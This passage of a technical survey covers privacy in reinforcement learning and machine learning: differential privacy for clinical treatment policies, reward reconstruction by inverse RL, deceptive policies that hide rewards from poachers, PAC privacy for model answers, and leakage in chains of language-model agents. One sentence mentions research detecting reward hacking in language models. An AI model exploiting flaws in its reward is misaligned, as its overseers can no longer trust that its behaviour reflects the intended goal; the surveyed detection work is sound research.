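A system cannot count visits to every state when the state is a full medical record. In *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, He and Zhou (2026) instead let the system choose from a set of candidate functions, such as neural networks, that predict future reward. Each candidate's score rises with the reward it predicts and falls with its error on past patients. The system picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the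 score.

Every pick uses the data of all earlier patients, so the privacy loss adds up. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each of 10,000 picks could use an ε of only 0.001, while each of 100 picks could use 0.01. The method by He and Zhou therefore updates the policy once per batch of patients. Larger batches leave more ε for each update, but the system uses an outdated policy for longer. With the best batch size, regret grows as K^(3/5) for K patients, compared with √K without privacy. For a million patients, these terms are about 4,000 and 1,000 before other factors.

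Earlier papers claimed √K regret under joint DP for a simpler linear model by updating the policy only when enough new information had arrived. He and Zhou show that the proofs fail because privacy noise can make the measured amount of information decrease. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, faces the same problem and replaces the update rule with one that works with noisy measurements. The timing of the updates also depends on patients' data and could leak information, so the privacy proof has to cover it.

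Sarmasarkar's algorithms apply to generalised linear models, which include the logistic models that doctors use to predict recovery. The paper correctly describes the extra regret under joint DP as an additive correction to the non-private regret. Ignoring constants, this correction is at least 1/√ε times as large as the leading term, so at ε = 0.1 it is more than three times as large. A second algorithm uses shuffle DP, in which patients add some noise themselves and a trusted intermediary shuffles their messages before the system receives them.

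Some learning algorithms already add random noise to encourage exploration, which raises the possibility of privacy at no extra cost. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, prove that one such algorithm satisfies joint DP without any modification, with

ε = x + 2√(x·ln(1/δ)), where x = 2AK/(H²·ln(2HSA)).

This ε grows with the number of patients. For a problem the size of RiverSwim with δ = 10⁻⁵, it passes 1 at the thirteenth patient and reaches about 71 after 20,000. The proof assumes that neighbouring patients go through the same states and receive the same treatments, so the guarantee covers patients' outcomes but not their conditions. A clinic would still need to add noise.

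Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, studies a system that sends its policy to each patient, who follows it and returns a randomised message. The system therefore never sees her condition or treatment. This is how local DP can avoid the linear regret of central DP.

Richard shows that when each patient receives a single treatment and ε is at most 1, the lowest achievable regret is about S√(AK)/ε, where S is now the number of conditions. Without privacy it is about √(SAK). The extra factor of √S arises because the system cannot determine which condition a noisy outcome belongs to. In Richard's scheme, the patient prepares one bit for each condition and sets the bit for her own condition to 1 if the treatment worked. The rest are 0. She then reports a 1 as 1 with probability 1/2, and a 0 as 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With 100 conditions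 and ε = 1, an average message contains about 27 false 1s and at most one true 1.

For longer episodes, the best known upper bound is about H²S²√(AK)/ε, which improves on earlier work by a factor of H√A when ε is small. The lower bound is HS√(AK)/ε, smaller by a factor of about HS.

### What the other patients' view leaves out

Cuff and Yu's bound applies directly to joint DP with δ = 0. At ε = 1, an observer who knows everyone else's data and sees M_−k(U) learns at most 0.462 nats about patient k. If the only unknown is a one-bit condition, the limit is 0.111 nats, as with randomised response.

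The patient's own treatment can reveal far more about her condition. If the treatment is right 95% of the time for two equally likely conditions, anyone who sees it, such as a pharmacist, an insurer or a relative, gains at least 0.495 nats of information about her condition. That is more than four times what all the other patients could learn together. The learned policy makes the treatment easier to interpret because it shows which treatment goes with which condition. He and Zhou therefore state that joint DP protects a patient only if she does not disclose the actions prescribed to her. A trial that publishes every participant's treatment, as in Azize's example, cannot rely on joint DP if the treatments depended on the participants' conditions.

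Local DP does not hide the treatment from a bystander either. An MI limit on the treatment itself, like the one Cundy and Ermon placed on the virtual assistant, would address this leak, but it would also limit how often patients receive the right treatment. If a single treatment worked for both conditions, however, the clinic could give it to everyone and reveal nothing, much as the assistant did by buying a VPN.

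The conditional bound also leaves out what the policy reveals about groups, as it did for the hospital's identical bits. Suppose everyone with a certain gene variant responds to the same one of two drugs. Once the clinic has treated enough carriers to outweigh the noise, its policy shows which drug works, and therefore how any carrier responds. No system with low regret can keep this hidden, because treating later carriers well means giving them the drug that works.

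## A policy built from a private reward or model

A clinic's policy can reveal facts about its patients, and a policy can also reveal what the decision-maker wants or what it knows about its surroundings. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers whose patrols may show poachers where the animals are. *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2020) describes a company whose investments may alert competitors to a gap in the market.

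The rangers' secret is a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state. The company's secret is a set of transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each possible next state. The observer may see only a few actions or enough to work out the whole policy.

### Adding noise before planning

Gohari and colleagues add noise to the company's model and then plan as usual. For each state and action, the model lists the next states' probabilities, which must sum to one. Laplace or Gaussian noise could make some probabilities negative, so the algorithm draws a new list from a Dirichlet distribution, which always produces valid probabilities. The new list equals the true one on average, and a parameter k sets how close it tends to be.

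Two lists are neighbours if they differ in only two entries and the sizes of the two differences add up to at most b. An entry cannot change alone because the total is fixed. Planning is post-processing, so the DP guarantee for the noisy model also covers the policy and its observed behaviour. The algorithm draws the noise only once, so ε does not grow with the number of actions, unlike in the health app.

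The paper plots its results against k instead of ε, which makes the strength of the guarantee hard to judge. For an action with two equally likely outcomes, k = 100 gives a typical error of 0.05 in each probability. With b = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is then just under 5. Lowering k to 10 brings ε down to about 1.7 but raises the typical error to 0.15.

Gohari and colleagues define the cost of privacy as the gap between the total reward that the noisy model predicts for the policy and the policy's true expected total reward. They bound this gap by working backwards from the last step twice, once with the least favourable probabilities that the noise makes plausible and once with the most favourable. The gap cannot exceed the difference between the two results. They tested the bound on a problem in which a company chooses among four start-ups and on a random problem with 20 states, five actions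 and ten steps. The gap shrank as k rose in both problems, and the calculation for the larger one took about five seconds for each value of k.

The cost of privacy, defined here as the gap between the reward the company expects and the reward it gets, can differ from the reward it loses through privacy. Suppose one start-up succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. If the noise lowers the first figure to 0.45 and leaves the second unchanged, the company buys the second start-up. It expects a success rate of 0.5 and gets it, so the cost of privacy is zero, but its chance of success is 0.1 lower than it would have been without the noise.

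Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, protect rewards in the same way but also measure the loss against the best policy. They add Gaussian noise to every entry of the reward table, and two tables are neighbours if one entry differs by at most b. With b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 at ε = 1 and 23.5 at ε = 0.1. In their simulations, privacy at ε = 1.3 reduced the total reward by as little as 5%. As with the cloud-controlled plant, the protection this gives an agent depends on the size of b.

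### Reconstructing a reward from a policy

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether such guarantees stop an attacker from recovering the reward function. Their attacker knows the environment and the trained policy, and uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain given behaviour. This method searches for rewards that make the policy's action in each state beat the alternatives by a wide margin, while keeping the rewards small. More than one reward function always fits the policy. For example, if every state has the same reward, every policy may be optimal.

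The tests used 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to a goal while avoiding holes. Half the grids were 5×5 and half were 10×10. Prakash and colleagues trained eight private algorithms:

- value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, with noise in every update;
- four versions of deep Q-learning, including the method of Wang and Hegde;
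- three versions of PPO, a policy-gradient method.

They ran each algorithm ten times at eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10, and also without privacy. Two reward functions counted as neighbours if the Euclidean distance between them was at most 1.

Prakash and colleagues then measured how far each reconstructed reward was from the original, using three ordinary distances and a count of the states where the reconstructed reward had the wrong sign. None of the four measures showed a clear trend with ε, and the distances were similar to those without privacy. Deep Q-learning gave the most protection and value iteration the least. They conclude that making the policy private does not make the reward private.

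The flat results are poor evidence for that conclusion. At ε = 0.1, the deep-learning methods add noise with a standard deviation of 94,229 to quantities that can change by at most 1. A network trained with that much noise can hardly depend on the reward, so the reconstruction should have become much worse. Since it did not, the distances probably change very little with leakage, perhaps because the reconstruction is far from the true reward even without noise. Running the attack on a policy trained without the reward would have tested this.

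The stated ε is also too low for value iteration, because the noise settings match the standard formula for a single release, but the algorithm adds noise at every update and may make thousands of them. Some of the reward did leak here. The reconstruction clearly showed a row of obstacles in one small grid, but it missed the central region of a large one.

### What an attack can prove about each measure

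DP limits how well an observer can tell two neighbouring reward functions apart, so even a perfect reconstruction of a reward's outline need not contradict it. A direct test would train the algorithm many times on each of two neighbouring reward functions and have an attacker guess which one produced each policy. If the two are equally likely and the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the attacker should be right at most 73.1% of the time, so a higher success rate would show that the guarantee is false.

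The mutual information between the reward function and the policy measures what the policy reveals about the outline. Suppose an attacker has a list of the twelve 5×5 grids, all equally likely, and uses the policy to identify the right one nine times in ten. The mutual information between the grid and the policy must then be at least 1.92 nats, out of a possible 2.48.

The same success rate requires a DP parameter of at least 4.6 for some pair of grids. By the group rule, an algorithm with ε = 1 allows a parameter of up to 5 between rewards at a distance of 5, so it could leak this much and still satisfy its privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the limit for the same grids would be 0.5, and the attack would prove that there was an error in the algorithm or its privacy analysis.

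A failed attack proves much less. It sets no upper limit on either measure, because a better attacker might succeed.

### Later tests of reward privacy

Chirra and colleagues check whether the recovered reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one. They argue that closeness is the wrong way to compare rewards. If one site is worth 1 and another 1.01, a tiny change in those values can reverse which is better. Multiplying all rewards by ten is a large change, but it doesn't affect which decision is best.

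They first examine an older defence, which makes the policy as random as possible while keeping the average reward above a set minimum. They prove that an observer who knows this policy exactly can recover the ranking of all policies, whatever the minimum. The randomisation systematically favours better choices, so the probabilities reveal the ranking. In three of their test environments, ten observed runs were enough to recover a reward whose best policy was almost optimal under the true reward.

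Their own deceptive method also sets a minimum reward, but within that limit it steers the agent towards misleading states. They compared it with Wang and Hegde's differentially private Q-learning. With private Q-learning, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.31 in random environments, 0.09 in a four-room maze and 0.11 in FrozenLake. With the best version of the deceptive method, it was 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05, and with another version it was 0.67, 0.22 and 0.34. Private Q-learning therefore hid the reward nearly as well as the best deceptive version and better than the other. The comparison includes no ε and no non-private baseline, so it cannot show how much of this protection came from DP.

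*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes privacy, which leaves an observer uncertain, from deception, which leads the observer to a false belief. Deception can fail if the observer knows the method, because the observer can run the method on each candidate reward and see which one produces the observed behaviour. Chirra and colleagues tested observers who expected deception, but those observers only clustered the visited states, and they recovered less than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did.

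Private training has also become more practical. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) reports only a limited loss of performance on tasks harder than those earlier methods had attempted. However, its guarantee covers a single training trajectory, so it does not protect a reward function shared by all the trajectories. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies reward reconstruction to language models. It tries to recover five known reward models from the change in behaviour they caused, in order to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

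### How much of the reward a policy carries

Suppose rangers guard three sites worth 3, 2 and 1, and poachers consider all six orders of the sites by value equally likely. The rangers could always visit the most valuable site. They could also choose a site at random with probability proportional to e^(value/2), which gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. They could then either choose again for each visit or keep the first choice. In the table, any two orders are neighbours and MI is in nats.

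| Policy | Average value | ε, one visit | MI, one visit | ε, unlimited visits | MI, unlimited visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best site | 3 | none | 1.10 | none | 1.10 |
| New random site each visit | 2.32 | 1 | 0.078 | none | 1.79 |
| One random site, kept throughout | 2.32 | 1 | 0.078 | 1 | 0.078 |

The second policy is the kind that Chirra and colleagues warn about. No policy with the same average value can leak less through a single visit, but poachers who watch a few hundred visits can rank all three sites. In the long run it reveals more than always visiting the best site, which doesn't reveal the order of the other two. The third policy is made by adding suitable noise to the values and then planning, but it has a 19% chance of keeping the rangers at the worst site permanently.

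*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) separates the information that a task requires an agent to reveal from the rest:

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C).

Here S is the secret, V is everything the observer sees, and C is the part of V that the task requires. The second term is avoidable. The rangers can avoid most of the 1.79 nats, because the third policy earns the same on average and leaks 0.078 nats.

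With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that take a fixed action in each state, so the MI between such a policy and its environment cannot exceed n·log m. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an optimal policy carries exactly this much information about the transition probabilities if all environments are equally likely beforehand. This is because swapping action labels turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and five actions, the policy leaks 46.4 bits.

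The same count limits how much such a policy can reveal about a reward function. In a 5×5 FrozenLake grid with four actions, the limit is 50 bits, which is enough to convey an outline of the reward function but not its exact value in every state.

Calculating the actual leak requires a prior over reward functions. For example, if the poachers already knew which site was worth 1, only two orders would remain and no policy could leak more than 0.693 nats. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers attackers' goals with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which also requires a prior because it weighs how well each reward explains the behaviour against how plausible that reward was beforehand.

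### Training a policy to keep an observer uncertain

*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* builds the prior and the observer into the training objective:

maximise H(Z | Y) subject to expected total reward ≥ ζ.

Z is the chosen secret, Y is the sequence of sensor readings that the observer sees, and ζ is the minimum acceptable reward. The observer and the designer both know the policy and how the system behaves, so the algorithm can calculate the observer's exact beliefs after any sequence of readings and does not need a trained discriminator like Cundy and Ermon's. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with time, so for long tasks the algorithm averages over a sample of them.

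In the first tests, a robot crossed a grid covered by five sensors, each of which missed it 30% of the time. When the secret was whether the robot's last position was in a secret area, the trained policy left 0.888 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. When the secret was which of three cells the robot had started from, 1.01 of a possible 1.58 bits remained. In both cases, the reward was just above the minimum of 0.3.

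In a smaller problem, the secret was the agent's progress through a task, and 1.115 of the 1.585 bits of uncertainty about it remained. The observer's best guess was wrong 38.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for policies trained only to act more randomly. The trained policy hid the secret better because it accounted for what the sensors could distinguish.

These secrets are states, but the same objective could protect a reward function drawn from a known prior. The entropy of the secret would then be fixed, so maximising opacity, the observer's remaining uncertainty, would be the same as minimising MI. The two goals can differ when the policy affects the secret. If the robot never enters the secret area, the readings reveal nothing and MI is zero, but an observer who knows the policy already knows the robot stayed out, so opacity is also zero. Opacity is the better measure if the aim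 is to keep the observer uncertain.

Opacity differs from DP in that it is an average. This difference is more important than the one the paper draws, which is that DP relies on added noise while opacity comes from the design of the policy. DP does not always need noise, since the virtual assistant satisfied it by buying a VPN.

In the paper's example of a policy that benefits from memory, a robot has two steps to enter one of two rooms, chosen at random, and each room has a sensor that detects the robot half the time. The policy waits one step before moving, so the sensors get only one chance to detect the robot. This leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot is in the secret room, compared with about 0.41 for the best policy without memory. Yet in half the runs the sensor reveals the room with certainty, so if the two rooms count as neighbours, δ must be at least 0.5 for any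 finite ε.

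## A trained model that answers a million chosen questions

A trained classifier can reveal the records it was trained on, much as a policy can reveal the reward it was optimized for. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on private photographs and sells its answers without releasing the model. A customer can choose each question after studying the earlier answers, and the company has to decide how much noise to add to each answer to protect the photographs.

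Membership inference is an attack in which someone tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. It matters most when membership is itself revealing, for example when every record comes from a patient with the same disease.

### From mutual information to an attacker's success

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy by what an attacker cannot do. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) The data owner draws a dataset S at random from a known distribution and releases an output Y. The release is PAC private if no attacker who knows the distribution and the procedure can pass a stated test with more than a stated probability. The test might be telling whether one record is in S, or reconstructing all of S.

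Let p₀ be the best possible success rate before seeing Y, and p the success rate afterwards. Xiao and Devadas prove that

p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; Y).

The left side is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability p₀. The proof compares the real attacker with one who sees the output for an unrelated dataset and therefore succeeds with probability at most p₀. The KL divergence between the two situations is exactly the MI, and recording only whether each attacker succeeds cannot increase this divergence. So p is at most p₀ + √(MI/2).

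If the owner includes each record with probability 1/2, an attacker can infer membership with 50% accuracy by guessing. A budget of 0.25 nats limits the attacker's accuracy to 84%, and a budget of 2⁻¹⁰ nats limits it to 52.2%. A budget of 0.693 nats or more sets no limit, because 0.693 nats is the whole entropy of one record's membership. The inequality also covers other attacks. For example, if the attacker must pick the right one of 100 equally likely records, a leak of 1 nat allows a success rate of at most 36%.

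### Why separate budgets fail when questions adapt

For a question with a numerical answer, the owner can calculate the answer for every possible dataset and find the variance v of those answers. Adding Gaussian noise of variance v/(2b) keeps the leak below b nats. A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the leak is at most ½·ln(1 + 2b), which is less than b.

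When the questions are fixed in advance and each answer has fresh noise, the total leakage from several answers about the same dataset is at most the sum of their separate leakages. Given the dataset, the answers are independent of one another, so an earlier answer can only reduce what a later one adds. Xiao and Devadas write that the total can exceed the sum even with fresh noise, which is too pessimistic for this case.

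The sum fails when the observer chooses questions based on earlier answers. Suppose there are 128 equally likely datasets, and earlier answers have narrowed them to two, A and B. The observer asks a question that the model trained on A would answer with 1 and every other model would answer with 0. Under the original prior, A has probability 1/128, so the answer's variance is 0.0078. For this observer, A has probability 1/2, so the variance is 0.25. If the noise were set using the original prior and a budget of 0.001 nats, the answer would leak 0.031 nats, about 30 times too much. Learning more reduces the variance of the answer to a fixed question on average, but an observer who adapts can pick a question whose answer now has a higher variance.

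*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes an earlier remedy that also limits the leak under every possible prior. With it, the owner must either add about as much noise as a worst-case guarantee requires or accept a bound on the total leak that grows with the square of the number of answers.

### Tracking what the observer believes

Zhu and colleagues instead have the service track what an ideal observer would believe. The company starts with a pool of records and randomly assigns each one to 64 of 128 subsets. It trains one model on each subset, with fixed random seeds so that the subset alone determines the answers. It secretly picks one subset S and uses the model trained on S for every answer. Picking a new subset for each answer would not help, because after ten picks the company would have used any given record at least once with probability 99.9%.

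Let P_{t−1} be the probability of each subset given everything the observer has seen before question t. At first every subset has probability 1/128. The service then repeats five steps.

1. The observer sends a question, chosen in any way from the earlier questions and answers.
2. All 128 models answer it. Each answer is a list with 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others.
3. The service measures how much the answers vary, weighting each model by P_{t−1}, and sets Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_t so that the leak under P_{t−1} is at most b_t nats. Directions in which the answers do not vary get no noise.
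4. It adds the noise to the secret model's answer to get R_t, and returns the label with the largest entry.
5. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

 P_t(s) ∝ P_{t−1}(s) · exp(−½·(R_t − M_t(s))ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (R_t − M_t(s))),

 where M_t(s) is the answer from the model trained on subset s.

The update uses all of R_t, but the customer sees only a label, so the update assumes an observer who knows more than the customer does.

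To show that the budgets add up, let H_t be the questions and noisy answers up to step t. The chain rule gives

I(S; H_T) = Σ_t [ I(S; M_t | H_{t−1}) + I(S; R_t | M_t, H_{t−1}) ].

The first term is zero, because the observer chooses the question from the history alone and has no other source of information about S. For the second term, step 5 ensures that P_{t−1} is the true distribution of S given any history, so step 3 keeps the leak within b_t for any question. The average over all histories is therefore also at most b_t, and the total leak is at most the sum of the budgets. If the budgets are equal, their sum grows in proportion to the number of answers, and the limit on the attacker's advantage grows roughly with the square root of that number.

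### Accuracy at almost no budget

Zhu and colleagues tested the service on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on five other datasets. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer, it labelled 87.79% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A million answers use at most 10⁶ × 2⁻³² = 0.000233 nats. The square root of half this total is 0.0108, so membership inference can succeed at most 51.08% of the time, as they report.

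The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model trained on the whole pool | Half the pool, no noise | 2⁻⁸ nats per answer | 2⁻³² nats per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 97.37 | 95.80 | 93.52 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 84.02 | 77.79 | 75.56 | 56.11 |
| Census income, 2 classes | 87.39 | 87.17 | 86.68 | 85.84 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 87.10 | 85.13 | 84.46 | 69.10 |

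Accuracy hardly changes once the budget falls below 2⁻¹⁶ nats. Zhu and colleagues explain that the service needs little noise when most of the models agree, but at 2⁻³² nats their formula gives little noise only when all of them agree. If 127 models answer "cat" and one answers "dog", the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,800, while the two answers are only 1.4 apart. The noise acts only along the line between "cat" and "dog", so the service in effect picks one of them at random. If all 128 models answer "cat", there is no variance and the service adds no noise. A smaller budget therefore changes little, because unanimous answers stay exact and disputed ones are already almost random. On film reviews, up to 62% of the service's answers could be random in this way.

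Confidence scores would not work as well as labels, because they differ slightly between models even when the labels agree. With scores, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2⁻³² nats falls to 33.41%.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked the service, using an attacker who knows all 128 subsets and makes the best possible guess from the answers. After a million questions at 2⁻³² nats each, the attacker's guesses about membership were right 49.85% of the time, no better than chance. At 2⁻²⁰ nats, the inequality sets no limit after a million answers, but the guesses were right only 52.49% of the time. At 2⁻¹² nats, the attacker identified every member after 600,000 answers. The attacker asked about random images from the pool, so better-chosen questions might reveal more.

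A company can also use the answers to train a model it is free to publish. Zhu and colleagues had the service label 210,000 images from a public collection and kept the 40% whose labels were clear despite the noise. At this budget, nearly all of these must be images on which the 128 models agreed. A new model trained on them reached 91.86% on CIFAR-10, better than the service that supplied the labels. Publishing the new model leaks nothing beyond the 210,000 answers, because training on them is only post-processing. Membership inference from those answers succeeds at most 50.49% of the time.

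### What the match with differential privacy covers

Zhu and colleagues say the 51.08% limit is the same guarantee as DP with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who starts at even odds succeeds against an (ε,δ)-DP system with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Setting this bound to 51.08% gives ε ≈ 0.043, so their arithmetic is right. By the same method, ε = 1 corresponds to 0.111 nats, exactly what randomised response at ε = 1 leaks about a fair coin.

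The match holds only for an attack that starts at even odds. If the attacker has to pick one of 100 equally likely values for a record, this DP guarantee limits success to about 1.04%, while an MI budget of 0.000233 nats allows up to 1.22%. As with the hospital's bit, the MI budget would also permit full disclosure of one person's membership in one run out of 3,000. For attacks on many records at once, the comparison favours PAC privacy. Its bound covers the whole subset, and an observer trying to identify the right one of the 128 subsets succeeds less than 1% of the time after a million answers. Under DP, the group rule raises ε from 0.04 for one person to 4 for a group of 100.

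A larger difference is what each guarantee keeps secret. PAC privacy protects the random choice among the 128 subsets and assumes that the observer already knows the pool. DP holds for every dataset, so it can protect a person's presence in the pool.

Suppose a hospital offers such a service to label photographs of skin as "benign" or "malignant". One patient's photograph looks harmless but carries the label "malignant". The 64 models trained on her record have memorised that label, and the other 64 label the photograph "benign". Someone with a copy of the photograph submits it ten times. The models are evenly split, so each answer is close to a fresh coin flip, and "malignant" appears at least once with probability 99.9%. If her record were not in the pool, all 128 models would label the photograph "benign", so "malignant" would never appear.

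The ten answers leak at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ nats about which subset the hospital chose. But a single answer of "malignant" proves that the hospital holds her record, so DP for the pool would require a δ of at least 0.999. A patient with a typical photograph doesn't face this risk, because adding her record would not change any model's answer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that security against an observer who knows the pool extends to a realistic one who knows less. This is true for guesses about the chosen subset, but a less informed observer may want to learn who is in the pool. Assuming that the observer knows the pool is reasonable if it is a public register from which the company draws a sample, but not if it is a hospital's entire list of patients.

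### The case for an average guarantee

Zhu and colleagues use an average because nobody has a useful bound on the worst case for neural networks. DP noise depends on the system's sensitivity, which is NP-hard to calculate exactly in general. Useful bounds exist for simple models, but changing one record could completely change the label a neural network gives. *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* likewise describes tight worst-case analysis as a significant challenge in many applications.

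The usual way around this is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and publish a noisy vote. One record can then change only one vote, but for a fixed total ε, the noise on each vote must grow with the number of answers. When Zhu and colleagues set both methods to limit membership inference to 73.11%, the accuracy of the noisy vote fell towards random guessing as the number of answers grew. DP training avoids this problem by protecting the model's weights, so the owner can publish them and answer any number of questions. The best accuracy they cite for CIFAR-10 without outside data is 72.32% at ε = 1. In both comparisons, the DP methods protect more because they also cover membership of the pool.

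Xiao and Devadas consider a simpler case, publishing the average of about 30,000 images drawn at random from CIFAR-10. To keep the leak to at most 1 nat, their method adds noise with an average length of 0.28, while a worst-case analysis requires 17.7, about 63 times as much. But 1 nat is a loose limit, because revealing outright whether one image was included leaks only 0.693 nats.

An owner may also not need protection against the worst case. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that real attackers may know much less than the attackers DP guards against.

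Mayuri Sridhar, a co-author of *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, argues that an algorithm that performs well in varied settings can be private with little loss of performance. In MIT's *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data*, she says "you can essentially get privacy for free". The results on census data support this for the choice of subset. The patient with the unusual photograph is still worse off, because the models disagree on her record.

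### The reply from differential privacy

Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, reply that an assumption about the data becomes an assumption about the attacker when a privacy definition includes it. If the assumption is wrong, nobody can undo the resulting leak, whereas researchers can later correct an error caused by a wrong model in a medical study. They imagine a report that the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees with COVID-19 is over a billion dollars. Jeff Bezos is probably one of the 100, and noise scaled to the wealth of typical employees would not hide that.

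In their second example, a chosen question reveals a secret even when the model of the data is correct. Suppose 100 people each have 10,000 features and one secret label, all independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. An attacker who knows one person's features asks for a weighted sum of the correlations between the features and the label, using that person's features as the weights. That person's record adds or subtracts 10,000, depending on their label. Everyone else together contributes a random amount of around 1,000, so the total reveals the label. Noise based on an average record would be around 100, too little to hide the label, while DP noise would be around 10,000.

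The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues partly answers this objection, because the service sets the noise after it sees the question. If a question is aimed at one record, the models trained on that record disagree with the rest, and the service adds more noise. But the proof holds only if the observer knows nothing about the chosen subset except what the service has revealed. If the company uses the same subset for a second product and that product leaks information about it, the observer may have narrowed the candidates to a few while the service still sets the noise as if there were 128. The service would then add too little noise, as in the example with A and B, whereas a DP guarantee holds whatever else the observer learns.

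Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to predict a system's accuracy, but not to guarantee its privacy. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) makes progress in this direction. It shows that a DP service can answer T questions with an amount of training data that grows with a power of log T instead of √T. The amount also grows as the 3.5th power of the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is, so the result probably helps little with large neural networks. When questions can depend on earlier answers, the result covers only models that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

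### Using the whole budget

PAC privacy can also add more noise than the budget requires. The formula v/(2b) treats the noisy answer as Gaussian, and *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the underlying bound is exact only when that answer is Gaussian. Suppose half the models answer 0 and half answer 1. Releasing the answer without noise leaks 0.693 nats, so a budget of 1 nat requires no noise, but the formula still gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.35.

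Zhang and Vorobeychik propose Residual-PAC privacy, which measures the privacy that remains after a release. Its main form is the conditional entropy of the data given the output, up to a constant. As with opacity for a fixed secret, setting a minimum on the remaining privacy amounts to setting a maximum on MI. The practical gain comes from choosing the noise through a game in which the owner picks the smallest noise that meets the target and an attacker responds with the best inference strategy. The solution uses the privacy budget exactly, and in their experiments it gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than either PAC privacy or DP.

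If an owner replaced the ideal attacker with a trained one, this method would overstate the remaining privacy, as Cundy and Ermon's discriminator did. The method would also save little at 2⁻³² nats per answer, because the noise is so large that the result is almost exactly Gaussian.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends PAC-private answers from labels to generated text, with noise set by how much a group of models disagrees.

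### Databases built on PAC privacy

*PAC-Private Databases* (Sridhar, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to database queries. Its system, PAC-DB, runs each query on 128 random halves of the customer list and uses the variance of the results to set the noise. It needs no analysis of the query's sensitivity, but it does 128 times the work.

*SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a single query that takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. The system turns each customer's identifier into 64 scrambled bits, exactly half of them 1s, and each bit determines whether the customer belongs to the corresponding one of 64 samples. The query updates 64 running totals at once as it reads each row. The system rejects queries that would return protected columns directly. The paper states that a budget of 1/128 nats limits membership inference to 53%, but the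 inequality gives 56%.

The system can also reshuffle the samples for every query, which gives each query its own budget but sets none for the session. An observer who repeats a query gets a result from a new random half each time, and the average of these results approaches the true total for the whole database. Zhu and colleagues keep one subset throughout to avoid this kind of problem.

Battiston and colleagues want to protect a customer's presence in the database, but the bound covers only presence in the chosen sample. The system returns a blank with a probability equal to the share of the 64 samples that contain no matching rows. A query that matches one customer therefore returns a number about half the time, while a query that matches nobody always returns a blank. As with the patient's photograph, a single number shows that the customer is in the database.

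## A chain of language-model agents

A language-model agent can expose data it never trained on, because it reads confidential records while handling a request. Suppose an employer asks a clinic when an employee can return to work. One agent reads the employee's medical record, a second checks the clinic's confidential legal advice, and a third writes the reply. Each agent passes a message to the next, and the employer sees only the reply.

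### An exponential bound on leakage

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model a chain of N agents. Agent i receives the previous agent's message O_{i−1}, some task inputs D_i and a secret S_i that no other agent can read. It then produces the message

O_i = A_i(O_{i−1}, D_i, S_i).

The local leakage of agent i is I(O_i; S_i), the MI between its message and its own secret. The global leakage, I(O_N; S_1,…,S_N), is what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The model assumes that the secrets are independent of one another and that each affects later messages only through the message its agent passes on. If the local leakage of agent i is at most c_i, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that

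I(O_N; S_1,…,S_N) ≤ Σ_i 2^(N−i) · c_i.

For five agents with the same limit c, the bound is (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1)c, or 31c. The paper concludes that leakage can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and that the earliest agents contribute most of it.

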